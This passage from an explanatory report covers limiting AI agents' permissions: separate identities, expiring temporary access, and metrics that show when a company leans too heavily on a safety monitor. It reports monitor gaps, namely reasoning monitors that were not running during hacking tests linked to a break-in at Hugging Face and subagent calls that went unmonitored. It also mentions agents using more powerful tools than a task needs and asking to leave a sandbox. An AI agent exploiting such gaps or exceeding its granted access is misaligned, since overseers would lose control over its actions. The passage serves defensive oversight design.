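This works only if the logs show which agent did what. If an agent borrows an engineer's credential, the engineer's activity makes the agent's unused permissions look necessary. NIST says the old advice against sharing credentials applies to agents too. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity and recording the role it used, the resource it reached and the person it was acting for.

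A short record can make a necessary permission look unused. If an agent needs a permission on one day each year, a 90-day record has about a 75% chance of missing it. The company can still remove the permission from the agent's everyday role if the agent can get it back temporarily for the yearly task.

A policy drafted from an agent's logs can also include permissions the agent doesn't need, because agents sometimes use a powerful tool when a more limited one would do. Someone therefore has to compare the draft with the agent's tasks. Similarly, AWS warns against widening access whenever an agent gets a permission error, without checking whether the request was legitimate.

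The company can also use the monitor's decisions to adjust permissions. If the monitor keeps flagging the same harmless action, such as downloading a file from one trusted site, the company can add a narrow rule that allows it without review. If the monitor keeps correctly blocking an action that no task needs, the company can remove the permission so that it no longer relies on the monitor to catch every attempt.

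### Making temporary access expire

Temporary access, like the leases that Parkinson and colleagues propose, is the best available answer to NIST's question about unpredictable tasks. Microsoft also recommends it, and warns that temporary access becomes permanent in practice unless it expires automatically.

AWS recommends credentials that last between 15 and 60 minutes, while under the Australian-led guidance they should expire when the job is complete. Using both limits helps because the time limit ends access if a job hangs, and expiry on completion keeps the agent from carrying leftover access into its next task. With both limits, an agent that needs an extra permission for one hour a month would hold it about 0.14% of the time.

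The agent shouldn't be able to renew or widen its own access. The Australian-led guidance also says agents shouldn't pass permissions to other agents without approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted what. Companies also need a way to end access early. Microsoft advises them to practise disabling an agent and replacing its credentials before an emergency.

If requests for temporary access are frequent, people can start approving them out of habit. For routine needs, a fixed rule can grant the permission when a matching task starts, so people only have to consider unusual requests.

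### Signs that the monitor is carrying too much

Trębacz and colleagues track how often Codex requests to leave its sandbox, how many of those requests Auto-review approves, how much delay Auto-review adds, how often users override it and which commands it flags most. A company can use similar measures to notice when it is relying too heavily on a monitor.

The number of **alarms per reviewer** shows whether reviewers have time to check them all. At five minutes per alarm, one person can check 96 in an eight-hour day. If 150 arrive, the reviewer must either spend about three minutes on each or leave 54 unchecked. Reducing the agent's access is then a better first step than raising the alarm threshold.

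A high approval rate is ambiguous on its own, so a company should also test whether reviewers catch planted dangerous requests. If they do, narrow rules can take over the routine approvals. If they don't, the reviewers' approval offers little protection and the agent needs tighter limits.

The **override rate** is the share of a monitor's blocks that people reverse. If users reverse 40 of 50 blocks, either the monitor is stopping legitimate work or the users are overriding it without thinking, and checking a sample would show which. A count of blocks alone doesn't reveal either problem. At Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 contained a denial by auto mode. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the monitor is useful, but doesn't report how many of the denials were correct.

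**Unused access** is the share of an agent's permissions that it hasn't used in, say, 90 days. It can give the earliest warning, because the other measures change only after the agent does something that needs review. But a simple count can be misleading, because one unused permission to delete a database matters more than 50 unused permissions to read public pages.

These measures can also improve for bad reasons. A company that stops monitoring some of its agents will have fewer alarms per reviewer, and one that permanently grants every requested permission will have fewer overrides. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) therefore want independent evaluators to check how much activity a monitor covers, as well as how accurate it is and how quickly someone reviews its flags.

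Coverage can also mislead if a company measures it only by volume. Charnock and colleagues write that OpenAI reported its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal agents' traffic. But the monitors that read its models' reasoning weren't running on the hacking tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. When the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's internal monitoring, it found that the monitoring missed all calls by subagents (helpers that an agent starts). Reporting coverage separately for the most dangerous permissions would make such gaps easier to find.
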